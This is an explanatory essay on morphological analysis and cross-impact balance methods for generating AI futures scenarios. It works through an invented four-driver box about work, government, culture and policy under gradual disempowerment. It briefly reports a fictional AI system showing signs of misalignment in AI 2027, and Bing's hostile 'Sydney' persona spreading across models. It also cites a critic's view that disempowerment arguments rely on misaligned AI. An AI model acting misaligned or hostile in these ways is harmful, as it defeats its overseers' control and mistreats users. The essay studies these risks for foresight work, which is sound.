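# Morphological analysis and cross-impact balances for generating AI futures

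## Futures as combinations of driver states

Morphological analysis and cross-impact balance analysis are methods for working out which futures are possible when many things could change at once. In both, analysts first list the main factors that will shape the future in question and the few forms each factor could take. They then check every combination of those forms, usually with software, and discard the inconsistent ones. The remaining combinations serve as outlines for written scenarios. People have used the two methods to design engines, reorganise defence agencies and plan energy policy, and some researchers have applied them to AI.

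### Drivers, states and configurations

A driver is a factor that shapes the future and can take several mutually exclusive states. In any one future, each driver is in exactly one state. For example, one driver could be work (most adults have paid work or most do not) and another could be government (it can enforce rules on AI companies or it cannot). The four combinations of these states fit in a two-by-two grid.

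| | Government can enforce rules on AI companies | Government cannot enforce rules on AI companies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most adults have paid work | A | B |
| Most adults have no paid work | C | D |

Each of the four cells is a configuration, meaning one state chosen for every driver. Cell D contains only two facts, and nothing about how the jobs disappeared, why the regulators lost control or how people pay their rent. Adding those details turns the configuration into a scenario, which is an account of a possible future.

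The morphological box is the table of all drivers and their states. For two drivers, it can be a grid like the one above. For more drivers, analysts give each driver a column and list its states underneath. One state from each column makes up a configuration.

The trouble starts with the number of configurations. A third driver with two states (culture, say) doubles the four cells to eight, and a fourth doubles them again to sixteen. In general the number of configurations is the product of the numbers of states:

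Z = s₁ × s₂ × … × s_N

where N is the number of drivers and sᵢ is the number of states of driver i. Ten drivers with three states each give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 configurations. An analyst who spent one minute on each would need about 123 working days of eight hours. Ritchey (2022), in *General Morphological Analysis*, gives the case of seven drivers with six states each, which comes to 279,936. Extra drivers cost more than extra states. If one of the ten drivers gets a fourth state, the total rises by a third, to 78,732; an eleventh driver with three states triples it, to 177,147.

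A separate difficulty is that the drivers also act on one another. Weimer-Jehle (2023), in *Cross-Impact Balances (CIB) for Scenario Analysis*, points out that ten drivers have 90 possible influences among them, since each can act on nine others. In practice about half of these matter, so someone building a sound scenario by thought alone has to weigh some 45 relationships together. He compares this with the psychologist George Miller's 1956 estimate that people can reliably handle about seven items at once, a figure that later research has revised downwards. The comparison is loose, because Miller studied tasks such as repeating a list from memory and a scenario writer has paper and time, but 45 is still far more than seven.

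### The trouble with telling a story

Most people write scenarios without enumerating possibilities. Herman Kahn, who created the modern scenario in the 1950s and 1960s, held that formal techniques hinder imagination and that scenario writers should instead think hard about the problem. Expert groups still work largely this way, and Weimer-Jehle calls it by far the most widely used approach, except perhaps for scientific scenarios. Its most notable successes are the scenarios that Shell's planners wrote just before the 1970s oil crisis.

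One problem with relying only on the futures that come to mind is that a group with a few days and tens of thousands of combinations will examine only a handful, and these will tend to reflect whatever is vivid or recent. A team that meets in the month after a large cyberattack, for example, will probably write about cyberattacks and leave out other futures without meaning to.

Adding a detail to a story can lower but never raise the probability that the whole story comes true, because every detail has to be true. If a story has ten turns, and each has an 80% chance given the turns before it, the whole story has a chance of 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Yet readers tend to find a more detailed story more likely. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this with professional forecasters and analysts in 1982. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic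 relations in the following year. Others estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and such a suspension. The second group gave higher figures, although any future with both events also includes the suspension. The invasion made the suspension easier to believe by supplying a reason for it.

Detailed scenarios are improbable, but so is every complete configuration of ten drivers, and enumerating the configurations doesn't change that. Improbability alone therefore doesn't make a detailed scenario bad. The worry is that readers who see one well-told scenario will give it far more weight than the many alternatives they haven't seen.

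### One story, four cells or the whole box

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, is probably the best-known detailed narrative about the future of AI. It is a chronology of a fictional American company that automates its own AI research while a Chinese rival tries to catch up. The story splits into two endings when the company's overseers find signs that their system is misaligned and have to decide whether to slow down.

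Unlike a configuration, such a narrative gives events an order, dates and causes, so a critic can identify the step that seems wrong. But the reader cannot see how much depends on the assumptions held fixed before the fork. To find out what would follow if public opinion had turned against AI early on, or if a dozen companies had stayed level with one another, somebody has to write another story.

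The two-by-two grid is the usual compromise. A team picks the two drivers it considers most important and most uncertain, gives each two contrasting states, and writes one scenario per cell. The four scenarios are bound to differ on the two chosen drivers, and they fit on a single slide. Ritchey observes that typologies of this kind are really small morphological models, usually with two dimensions. The grid therefore leaves out most of the drivers that a full morphological box would include. If the problem has ten drivers with three states each, every cell of the grid leaves eight drivers open, which allows 3⁸ = 6,561 configurations. The writers choose one of these by feel, so they are again drawn to what is vivid or recent.

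With full enumeration, analysts keep all the columns and, following Weimer-Jehle's principle, count each combination as a possible scenario until somebody disproves it. They therefore need a reason to exclude a future, rather than a reason to include one as a storyteller would. In morphological analysis, they exclude a combination if two of its states cannot exist together, and in cross-impact balances, they exclude it if the combined influence of the other drivers pushes some driver towards a different state.

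Some evidence from psychology supports this kind of procedure. Weimer-Jehle takes up a comparison by the researcher Vanessa Schweizer with a debate that the psychologist Paul Meehl started in 1954, over whether experts or fixed formulas better predict individual cases, such as whether an offender will reoffend. The formulas generally did better. The parallel is limited because psychologists could check the predictions against what happened, and nobody can yet do that with scenarios for 2040. Enumeration also covers only what is in the morphological box, and the people who choose its columns are influenced by vivid memories like everyone else. Whether enumeration turns up futures that storytellers miss is an empirical question.

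### Where the two methods came from

The Swiss-American astrophysicist Fritz Zwicky turned the listing of combinations into a general method in the 1940s. In his *Halley lecture* at Oxford, Zwicky (1948) described the aim as an overview of all the possible solutions to a large problem, so that people could choose among them more rationally than if they had simply started work on one. He said that the Second World War had shown the need for this, since not even the richest nation could afford to try every line of weapons development, and that the method had worked for jet engines. He also thought that it could do the most good in sociology and statecraft, where prejudice makes it hardest to apply. Álvarez and Ritchey (2015), in *Applications of General Morphological Analysis*, reproduce his early box for telescope designs and one from 1962 for propulsion systems, which has six drivers and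 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 576 configurations.

Russell Rhyne adapted the morphological box to whole societies. He created his method, Field Anomaly Relaxation, at the Stanford Research Institute in 1971, according to a page of that name on the personal website daemon.be. He drew on Zwicky, on the psychologist Kurt Lewin's picture of societies as fields of interacting forces, and on an engineering technique of repeated filtering. *A Practitioner's Experience of Using Field Anomaly Relaxation (FAR) to Craft Futures* describes how Duczynski used the method to plan for Australian special forces. It sets out Rhyne's four steps: form a first view of how the future might unfold, build the box, strike out the pairs of states that cannot coexist, and arrange the remaining configurations on a tree showing which could lead to which. Tom Ritchey, at the Swedish defence research agency, then added computer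 support to morphological analysis. The Swedish Morphological Society, which publishes his work, credits him with more than 100 computer-aided projects since 1995.

Cross-impact work has a separate origin. *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (Weimer-Jehle, 2009) traces it to Theodore Gordon and H. Hayward, who in 1968 introduced a matrix for experts' judgements of how a system's main variables affect one another. They and their successors used such matrices to calculate probable developments. Critics objected that expert judgement was too soft to support elaborate calculations. Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle developed cross-impact balances in 2001 for a study of the liberalisation of European electricity markets, and published the method in 2006. It keeps the matrix but reduces the mathematics to adding and comparing scores.

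The two methods treat cause and effect differently. In morphological analysis, Zwicky deliberately studied relations between things that exist side by side instead of chains of causes, and Ritchey still has analysts judge only whether two states can coexist. Cross-impact balances depend on the direction of influence between states. Cell D of the grid, for example, combines mass joblessness with a government that cannot enforce its rules. A morphological analyst asks whether the two can occur together, and they plainly can. A cross-impact analyst also asks whether joblessness weakens the government and whether a weak government makes joblessness more likely, and judges each separately because one can be true without the other.

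The separate histories have left separate vocabularies, which is a nuisance for anyone who goes on to the original literature.

| Term | Ritchey | Rhyne, as Duczynski reports him | Weimer-Jehle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Driver | parameter | sector | descriptor |
| State | value or condition | factor | state or variant |
| Configuration | configuration | whole field configuration | scenario |

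The last entry is the most likely to mislead, because Weimer-Jehle counts configurations as scenarios before anyone has written narratives for them.

### Structural AI risk

Discussions of harm from AI long sorted it into misuse, where somebody uses a system for bad ends, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways its makers did not intend. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that these categories leave out a great deal because both focus on the last step before the harm. They compared AI to the railways before the First World War. On one prominent but disputed account, interlocking railway timetables forced European governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilisation, which helped start and spread the war even though the trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. Structural AI risk is harm of this kind, which arises from how AI and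 its social setting shape each other rather than from any single accident or misuse.

AI and its setting shape each other. Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate AI's effect on its setting with nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack. If AI makes it much easier to track submarines and mobile missiles, a state may start to fear for its ability to retaliate, and in a crisis even a defensively minded government would feel pressure to move first. The resulting war might not involve AI. Their example of the setting's effect on AI is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. The car detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the collision, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors when a new chief executive was reportedly thinking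 of closing their unit.

The Uber case also shows that the term does not describe a separate category of risks. The crash was an accident, or arguably negligence, but it also had structural causes. Almost any harm from AI will turn out to have some structural causes, so it makes little sense to ask what percentage of AI risk is "structural" without first saying how large the structural part has to be. It is better to ask how much the incentives contributed to a particular harm, and how much changing them would reduce it. The term does identify cases where replacing one person or company would barely alter the danger. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare these to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

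Enumeration is worth trying on such cases because the steepness of the slope usually depends on several drivers at once, each both a cause and an effect. AI changes how much employers need workers, which changes what governments can tax and whom they must listen to, which changes the rules under which companies build the next AI. Enumeration also helps because a state that is tolerable in one combination can be dangerous in another. In the invented grid, a government that cannot control AI companies may do limited harm while most adults still have work and the bargaining power that comes with it. Mass joblessness may be bearable if the government can still tax and redistribute. Cell D, where both problems occur together, is the most worrying, and someone who studied only work or only government could easily miss it.

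Storytelling is probably also less suited to this kind of harm than to most others, because plots usually rely on a villain or a malfunction, and here there may be neither. Mathematical simulation is not an easy substitute, since much of what historians and social scientists know about institutions and culture is not numerical. Weimer-Jehle describes cross-impact balances as a method for such problems, which are too complex to think through unaided and understood too qualitatively for a credible simulation.

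## Choosing the drivers and their states

A computer can quickly list every configuration of a morphological box, but people must first choose the drivers and their states, and neither morphological analysis nor cross-impact balances has a formula for that. Practitioners follow a rough order of work and a few rules. The harm from breaking the rules often shows only much later, when a panel can't agree on its judgements or half the configurations turn out to make no sense.

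### From a question to a box

The work starts with a question, a region and a date. "How will AI change society?" is too broad, because almost any factor bears on it. "How much say will ordinary people in a rich democracy have over their economy, government and culture in 2045?" is narrow enough to test a proposed driver by asking whether a different state of that driver would change the answer. The date determines which factors have time to change. A country's voting system can be treated as fixed over two years but could be a driver over thirty.

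The team then collects candidate drivers from published work, interviews and workshops, usually many more than it can use, and merges those that overlap. Two candidates are the same driver if the state of one determines the state of the other by definition, as with "share of adults in work" and "share of adults out of work". If the link comes from how the world works, as between joblessness and tax revenue, they are separate drivers, and the team examines that link in later steps.

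Some candidate drivers affect others in the box without being affected by them. World progress in AI is such an outside driver for Portugal, since nothing Portugal does about jobs or taxes will slow it much, but for the United States it belongs inside the system. A team can give an outside driver its own column, or hold it at one state and write that assumption down. Weimer-Jehle calls a driver passive if others affect it but it affects none of them, and shows how to take it out of the analysis and work out its state afterwards.

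Each remaining driver gets two to five states, which must be mutually exclusive and complete, so that every future fits exactly one. A state can describe a level at the chosen date (high unemployment) or a trend up to it (rising unemployment), but one driver shouldn't mix the two, because unemployment can be both high and falling. With only two states, a labour market in which people do 51% of the work falls into the same state as one in which they do 95%. With five, panellists often can't explain how neighbouring states differ.

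### Few drivers or many

The number of pairs of drivers is N(N − 1)/2, which gives 6 pairs for four drivers, 45 for ten and 91 for fourteen. If every driver has three states, each pair of drivers contains nine pairs of states, so a box with fourteen drivers has 819 pairs of states. Someone has to consider each of these pairs, and a cross-impact matrix requires considering them in both directions. A small box is also easier for a reader to keep in mind and argue with.

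But leaving a driver out fixes it at a state that nobody wrote down. If a box about AI and jobs has no driver for war, every configuration rests on the same unstated assumption about war. Researchers have used fourteen drivers for AI, drawn from a survey, and ten for interacting global crises. Weimer-Jehle's teaching example, an invented country called Somewhereland, has six drivers, one with two states and five with three, which gives 486 configurations. He also describes saving columns by working out a few scenarios for one part of the problem, then using each scenario as a state of a single driver.

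A worse way to reduce the number of columns is to drop the drivers that are hard to measure. Weimer-Jehle cites the French futures researcher Michel Godet, who deplored this habit among forecasters in 1983. In a box about AI, culture would probably be dropped first, even though some of the more worrying arguments about AI depend on it.

### The argument for gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their civilisation without any AI system seizing power or anyone misusing one, even if each system does what its operators specified.

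Kulveit and colleagues start by observing that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well. People partly steer these systems on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. But the systems have also always needed people to work at all, and Kulveit and colleagues think this need protects people more than deliberate steering does. It is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

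In the economy, people have influence because firms need their labour and pay them wages, which they then spend. Pay for labour has made up about 60% of American GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%, so firms mostly sell to people who earn their money by working. If AI does the work more cheaply, most people lose their wages and with them their influence over what firms produce. Competition pushes firms to replace their staff even if managers would rather keep them. Expectations can speed this up, since a student who thinks AI will soon do accounting has little reason to train as an accountant. In the milder version, people stay well off while a shrinking part of the economy produces what they want. In the severe version, AI systems outcompete them for land and energy until they can't afford necessities.

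Governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the police and army. States funded mainly by oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to be less accountable to them. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would be in a similar position. If machines also did the policing, it would no longer have to worry about officers who refuse orders.

Culture is the least familiar part of the argument. Ideas have so far needed people to hold and spread them, and an ideology that ruined its own communities tended to disappear with them, which put a rough limit on the damage. Once AI systems write, recommend and even consume much of what circulates, an idea can spread because it suits machines. Kulveit and colleagues' example is "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users and journalists publicised its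 outbursts, their accounts entered the training data of later models, and models from other companies now take on the same persona after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it persisted without any human community having to adopt it.

Each loss then speeds the others. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the profits on lobbying and shaping public opinion, which makes further replacement easier. Attempts at repair can also move the weakness elsewhere. If the state taxes AI profits and pays everybody an income, that makes up for the lost wages, but citizens who used to fund the state now live off it and have less to bargain with if it turns against them. In a later post, *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, Kulveit compares the usual replies to a shell game. Each reply relies on one system to correct another, such as the state regulating the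 economy or culture restraining the state, and seems reasonable until one notices that all the systems are losing their need for people at once. Because the three systems affect each other in these ways, there is good reason to put them in one box, where every configuration has to specify all of them together.

Kulveit and colleagues support their argument with historical analogies and reasoning about incentives. They don't measure how strong any of the links would be, and the conference version, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, is a position paper.

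### What the critics would change

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he presents as rough notes, Tom Davidson accepts that human wages would disappear but doubts that people would lose control. He argues that if AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the humans who own capital, and if they do earn wages, governments can tax those wages at more than half. He also expects people with money to constrain culture through what they buy, even after AI has taken over producing it. He finds it hard to see how presidents and the heads of AI companies would lose power to systems that tell them the truth and do what they want.

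Davidson concludes that the convincing versions of the argument either depend on misaligned AI (systems that don't reliably do what people want) or end with a small group holding nearly all the power. He guesses that a future in which AI is aligned and everyone still loses control is about a tenth as likely as either. But citizens who own no shares and hold no office would also lose any say under rule by a small group.

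*Gradual Disempowerment* gives partial answers. It cites an argument by Millidge that owning capital doesn't preserve power when technology changes fast, which used the example of England's landed aristocracy, who began the Industrial Revolution in a strong position and lost out to entrepreneurs. Kulveit and colleagues also note that culture shapes what people want, so whoever dominates the supply of culture can influence demand. A tax on AI helps only if the government still wants to collect it for the public's benefit, which is in doubt. Davidson's argument about timing is stronger. A slow process gives people years to see what is happening and respond, with help from AI, and if everybody is losing, everybody has a reason to act. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to defeat many such responses, since the more burdensome a restriction is, the more firms and countries gain by evading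 it. How often this would happen is an open question.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues on sociological grounds that the scenarios of gradual decline contain only feedback that makes matters worse, so that society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects people to organise for and against AI, countries to adopt it at different speeds, and some users to grow attached to it while others rebel. Expectations about AI could cause upheaval before the technology does, much as depositors can ruin a sound bank by rushing to withdraw their money. His criticism is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss how states, markets and cultures check one another and give reasons why the checks could fail. But they build an answer into their scenario, whereas a morphological box can leave open whether the checks hold.

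A team can draw up a morphological box without settling these disputes. Kulveit and Davidson largely agree on which parts of society matter, but disagree about how the loss of wages affects the other parts. That disagreement is about influences, so it belongs in the cross-impact matrix. At this stage, the critics contribute extra candidate drivers: who owns the AI systems, whether the systems are aligned, and whether people organise against them.

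### Kilian's classes of structural risk

Kilian's *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (2024, revised 2025) sorts structural risks into three classes by their cause. An "antecedent structural cause" is a social condition that makes AI more dangerous, such as a race between companies that leads one of them to release a model before testing it properly. In an "antecedent AI system cause", the technology's effects on society create the risk. Kilian's examples include recommendation algorithms that push users towards more extreme content, and the threat to nuclear deterrence that Zwetsloot and Dafoe described. In "deleterious feedback loops", society and technology keep driving each other. For example, China merges civilian and military research, the United States responds by restricting advanced chips, China speeds up its own chip industry, and mistrust grows on both sides.

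These classes could not serve as the states of a driver because most real cases fit more than one of them, and Kilian calls the sorting a chicken-and-egg problem. They work better as a check that a finished list of drivers covers both the effects that start with AI and the social pressures that shape the technology. A list that describes only AI, or only laws and institutions, would miss one of the two.

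Kilian traces all three classes to trust, power and incentives, which are too broad to use as they stand. "Trust" could mean one nuclear power's confidence in another or a reader's confidence in a newspaper, and the two could move in opposite directions. His proposed index of structural risk is closer to a list of drivers. It has four dimensions with two variables each:

- diffusion: how fast AI advances, and how widely it spreads
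- integration: commercial use, and military use
- policy: increases in good governance, and decreases
- dependence: that of individuals, and that of organisations

An index can count increases and decreases in policy separately, but in a morphological box they are states of one driver. Kilian also concedes that the dependence of organisations is quite similar to integration, so a team could merge it with commercial use. These two changes would reduce the eight variables to six drivers.

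*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) is another source of drivers. It presents the economic part of gradual disempowerment as a flowchart in which AI grows more capable, its use spreads, people lose paid work, and they can no longer afford to live. Each step suggests a driver except the last, which is the outcome of interest. The table sorts the main candidates for a small morphological box for the question about 2045.

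| Candidate | Where it comes from | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who does the paid work | Kulveit and colleagues | Keep |
| Citizens' hold over government | Kulveit and colleagues | Keep |
| Who makes the culture | Kulveit and colleagues | Keep |
| Policy on AI | Kulveit and colleagues; Kilian | Keep |
| Commercial use of AI | Kilian | Merge with paid work |
| Speed of AI progress | Kilian | Hold fixed as an outside driver |
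| Whether AI systems are aligned | Davidson | Hold fixed |
| Who owns the AI systems | Davidson | Leave out; policy covers part of it |
| Organised opposition to AI | Jedlička | Leave out; citizens' hold covers part of it |
| Whether people can afford necessities | *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* | Drop, because it is an outcome |

Somebody else could reasonably decide differently, especially about the two candidates that the box leaves out.

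### Common faults

The most tempting mistake is to make the outcome a driver. A team worried about disempowerment may add a column headed "Are people disempowered?", with the states yes and no. This doubles the number of configurations, even though the other drivers' states determine the answer by definition. When the panel scores influences, it will find that many drivers affect this column but that it affects none of them. The team should instead judge the outcome from the finished configurations. Citizens' power over government does belong among the drivers, even though it resembles an outcome, because a government that answers to voters will choose different AI policies.

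States usually overlap because one driver mixes several topics. "Strict regulation", "support for innovation" and "international cooperation" all sound like AI policies, but one government can pursue all three. A panellist's request to tick two boxes is a sign of overlap. A quick test is to place a few present-day countries in the table and see whether each fits exactly one state of each driver. If the topics are separate, each needs its own driver.

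Vague drivers are harder to notice, because everybody thinks they understand them. Suppose the driver "culture" has the states "healthy" and "degraded", and the panel has to judge how mass joblessness would affect it. One panellist thinks of music and films, and expects them to flourish because people will have time to make things. Another thinks of trust between neighbours and expects it to decline. Their scores have opposite signs, although they may agree about everything that would happen. If the organiser averages the scores, the result is close to zero, as if the panel had found that joblessness has no effect. Written definitions prevent most of this. In morphological analysis, these definitions and the recorded reasons for each compatibility judgement are part of what the Swedish Morphological Society's *List of Terms pertaining to Morphological Analysis* calls the audit trail.

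When a driver is missing, panellists keep answering "it depends" and naming the same factor. If three people in a row say that the effect of joblessness on government depends on whether the country is at war, the box probably needs a column for war.

A mistake specific to AI scenarios is defining states by what AI can do. Kilian still described widespread autonomous agents as where research was heading. A driver based on whether companies used such agents would have looked sensible then, but it would separate very few futures now. The warning sign is a state that is already true, or that everyone on the panel expects to be true within the coming year. States stay useful longer if they describe what a society does with AI, because one new model can make a capability routine in a few months, while tax systems and constitutions rarely change that fast.

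### The running example

The following box contains an invented example, small enough to check by hand, set in a rich democracy in 2045. In every configuration, AI can do most paid tasks more cheaply than people can, and AI systems do what their owners tell them. The example therefore excludes misalignment and covers the case that Kulveit and Davidson dispute.

| Driver | State | Test in 2045 |
| --- | --- | --- |
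| Paid work | People do most | People receive more than half of what employers spend on human and AI labour together |
| | AI does most | People receive half or less |
| Citizens' hold over government | Strong | Voters can replace the government, and the new one can reverse a policy that the largest AI companies want to keep |
| | Weak | Voters cannot do this, or the new government cannot |
| Culture | People make most of it | More than half of the time adults spend reading, watching and listening goes to works that a person composed |
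| | AI makes most of it | Half or less does |
| Policy | Limits on where AI may replace people | The law reserves whole occupations for people, and there is no payment of the kind described in the next row |
| | AI profits taxed and shared out | Taxes on AI profits pay every adult enough to live on |
| | Neither | The government does neither of these things |

The box has 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 configurations. Most rich democracies today are probably closest to the one where people do most of the work, citizens have a strong hold, people make most of the culture and policy is "neither". The configuration that Kulveit and colleagues fear most has the same policy state but the opposite state on the other three drivers.

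Every test in the table involves a compromise. The test for paid work measures spending because the argument about disempowerment depends on income. But if AI is cheap enough, it could do nine tenths of the tasks for a tenth of the bill and still leave the driver at "people do most". The test for culture counts hours, so an hour of background music counts as much as an hour-long sermon that changes somebody's life.

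Policy needed the most care because a government could well adopt both limits and taxes, as Kulveit and colleagues propose. The table puts such a government under "taxed and shared out", which keeps the states mutually exclusive but leaves out the limits. Splitting policy into two drivers, each with the states yes and no, would show both policies and give 2⁵ = 32 configurations, but it would add a fifth column.

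The most serious omission is other countries. Kulveit and colleagues warn that a country which restricts AI alone may fall behind those that don't. In this box, a government can drop its limits on AI because its citizens have lost influence over it, but not because the economy of a neighbour without limits is growing twice as fast.

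## Ruling out incompatible pairs in a morphological box

The running example has 24 configurations, few enough to read one by one. Most boxes have thousands, so analysts judge pairs of states instead. If two states cannot exist together, analysts can rule out every configuration that contains both. They call this check a cross-consistency assessment.

### Counting the pairs

While the number of configurations is a product, the number of pairs to judge is a sum over all pairs of drivers:

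D = Σ sᵢ × sⱼ (for all i < j)

where sᵢ is again the number of states of driver i. In the example, work, citizens' hold and culture have two states each. They form three pairs of drivers with 2 × 2 = 4 pairs of states each, which makes 12. Policy has three states and forms 2 × 3 = 6 pairs with each of the other three drivers, which makes 18. The panel therefore has 30 pairs to judge, six more than there are configurations.

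In a box this small, the check takes more work than it saves. It saves work in larger boxes because each new driver multiplies the number of configurations but only adds to the number of pairs. Ritchey (2015), in *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling*, calculates both numbers for boxes in which every driver has four states.

| Drivers | Pairs to judge | Configurations |
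| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 48 | 64 |
| 5 | 160 | 1,024 |
| 7 | 336 | 16,384 |
| 9 | 576 | 262,144 |

If each judgement took a minute, a panel would need 546 eight-hour days to judge the 262,144 configurations in the last row, but less than ten hours to judge the 576 pairs.

Excluding a pair of states removes every configuration that contains it. For the first exclusion, that is 1/(sᵢ × sⱼ) of all configurations, where sᵢ and sⱼ are the numbers of states of the two drivers. In a box with ten drivers of three states each, it removes a ninth of the configurations, or 6,561 of 59,049. Later exclusions usually remove fewer, because earlier ones have already removed some of the configurations that contain the pair.

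### Working through the matrix

The panel fills in a cross-consistency matrix, a table with every driver's states along both edges, so that each pair of drivers forms a block of cells. In Ritchey's procedure, an outside facilitator with no stake in the subject takes the panel through one block at a time. The facilitator first asks whether the two drivers constrain each other directly. If they don't, the block stays blank and all its pairs count as compatible. If they do, the facilitator goes through the cells and asks whether each pair of states can coexist. The panel marks a good fit with a hyphen, a possible but awkward pair with a K, and an impossible pair with an X. Software then deletes every configuration that contains a pair marked X.

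The word "directly" is there to stop panels from excluding a pair whose conflict depends on a third factor, which is a common mistake. Suppose a panellist wants to exclude "AI does most paid work" with a strong citizens' hold, because people without wages can't afford to organise. But a government could replace the lost wages by taxing AI profits and sharing them out. The conflict therefore depends on policy, and the panel should leave the pair open. An X would delete six configurations without any discussion of taxes. They include the two in which taxed profits support everybody and voters stay in control, which is roughly the future Tom Davidson expects.

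Ritchey tells panels to write down the reason for each mark during the session, unless it is obvious, because people soon forget or confuse their reasons. Clients will want to know why the panel thought a pair impossible. They will also ask for an example of a pair that it left open, so the panel needs reasons for its hyphens too.

The check, which Ritchey calls a "garbage detector", also exposes faults in the box. A first attempt usually shows that some concepts are too vague or too finely divided. If neighbouring states of a driver get the same marks everywhere, he merges them. If a state has no compatible partner in another column, that column is incomplete. For example, a box might have a column for who enforces the limits on AI, with the states "courts", "regulators" and "unions". None of these fits a policy without limits, so unless the panel adds the state "nobody", every future without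 limits will disappear from the results.

### Logic, evidence and values

Some pairs are contradictory because of what the words mean. In a model of Sweden's bomb shelter programme from the mid-1990s, one driver described where to build shelters and another the policy behind them. "Only largest cities" contradicted a policy of giving everyone in Sweden the same quality of shelter. Ritchey defends keeping both drivers despite their overlap, because one came from a feasibility study and the other from a government programme, and the contradiction showed where the study and the programme conflicted. The running example has no such pair, since each of its tests measures something different.

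Empirical constraints depend on what people know about the world. In a study at a disaster research centre in Kobe, Ritchey and his colleagues ruled out combining earthquakes with a strategy of preventing the hazard, because nobody can prevent earthquakes. Ritchey adds "yet", since such constraints may stop being true. In a box about AI in 2045, "the technology can't do that" is therefore a poor reason to mark a pair with an X.

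Normative objections concern what people find unacceptable or unwise. Ritchey lets panels exclude pairs on these grounds, and in his 2022 overview he asks them to do so carefully and to label such exclusions clearly. These exclusions make sense when the box contains options that somebody can refuse. Swedish fire chiefs, for instance, ruled out giving specialised chemical-accident equipment to crews not trained to use it. They agreed that this was possible but thought it would waste scarce equipment.

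A box of futures is different because disapproving of a future doesn't keep it from happening. The fire chiefs' X would have been a mistake in such a box, since this and similar problems had already occurred. In the running example, a panel might find it intolerable for AI to make most of the culture under a government that voters can't control. If the panel marks that pair with an X, it deletes six configurations, including the one that Kulveit and colleagues fear most, and anyone who then uses the box to look for dangers will miss it. The panel can instead record its disapproval with a separate flag that deletes nothing. Ritchey uses flags of this kind for pairs that are possible but too expensive, or that need a decision from senior management.

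### From 24 configurations to 20

In the running example, the panel excludes only one of the 30 pairs, "AI does most paid work" with "limits on where AI may replace people". Its recorded reason is that the reserved occupations are large enough that people still receive more than half of what employers spend on labour. The excluded pair occurs in 2 × 2 = 4 configurations, because citizens' hold can be strong or weak and either people or AI can make most of the culture. The table shows how many configurations remain.

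| | Limits | AI profits taxed and shared out | Neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People do most paid work | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| AI does most paid work | 0 | 4 | 4 |

In each of the 20 remaining configurations, the panel found no two states that exclude each other. A configuration can pass this test and still be unlikely, or unstable once it exists. The 20 include both the configuration closest to most rich democracies today and the one Kulveit and colleagues fear most.

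Ritchey finds that 1% to 10% of configurations survive in most boxes, but here 83% do. He also observes that a large share often survives in boxes about the distant future, because it is hard to rule out developments with confidence over a long period.

The one exclusion can be challenged, because the definition in the box requires the law to reserve whole occupations for people but doesn't say how many. A country that reserved only the jobs of judges and nurses would have limits and could still spend most of its labour budget on AI. The X is therefore justified only if the reserved occupations are large. A reader who rejects that assumption would restore the four configurations the X rules out.

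The example also shows that compatibility marks don't record what each policy would bring about. "AI profits taxed and shared out" and "neither" now have the same marks everywhere, so Ritchey's rule would merge them, even though a country where everyone gets an income from AI is very different from one where nobody does. Cross-impact balances capture this difference with scores for influence.

### A box for Norway's defence planners

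Johansen, in *Scenario modelling with morphological analysis*, describes a much stricter screen. In a 2007 defence study, a small group of experts built a box for the Norwegian Chief of Defence to cover every external threat to the country's security. Its drivers were the type of actor (four states), the actor's goal (four), the method (eight) and the means (six). Of the 768 possible configurations, which contain 176 distinct pairs of states, only 12 (1.6%) survived. The group sorted these into six classes of scenario, from strategic attack to ordinary crime.

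Most exclusions were uncontroversial, such as a lone individual waging a large-scale military campaign. But the group also ruled out a state taking military control of all of Norway. It could identify only Russia as a state that might want to, and judged that Russia lacked the capacity, given the forces required, the time needed to assemble them and NATO's ability to respond. This pair occurs in 24 configurations. The group also assumed that overthrowing the Norwegian government would require control of the whole territory, so all 192 configurations with regime change as the goal, a quarter of the box, were excluded.

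The second judgement is doubtful, since an attacker might try to topple a government by seizing only the capital. Johansen excludes "highly improbable" pairs as well as impossible ones, which fits poorly with his own case for the method. He argues that defence planners have to prepare for very unlikely, disastrous events, which ordinary scenario writing handles poorly, and the conquest of the country is such an event. He does give his reasons for both exclusions, so readers can find these judgements and disagree with them.

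### When "unlikely" turns into "impossible"

Panels easily slip from excluding impossible pairs to excluding unlikely ones, and the effect grows quickly because each exclusion removes many configurations. Suppose the panel in the running example keeps its first exclusion and adds five more, each for a reason its members would probably accept in a meeting.

| Excluded pair | Reason |
| --- | --- |
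| AI does most paid work; citizens' hold is strong | People without wages have little leverage |
| People do most paid work; citizens' hold is weak | Workers can strike |
| Citizens' hold is weak; AI profits taxed and shared out | The companies would block the tax |
| People do most paid work; AI makes most of the culture | A society that keeps people in work would keep its artists too |
| AI does most paid work; people make most of the culture | AI would be the cheaper artist as well |

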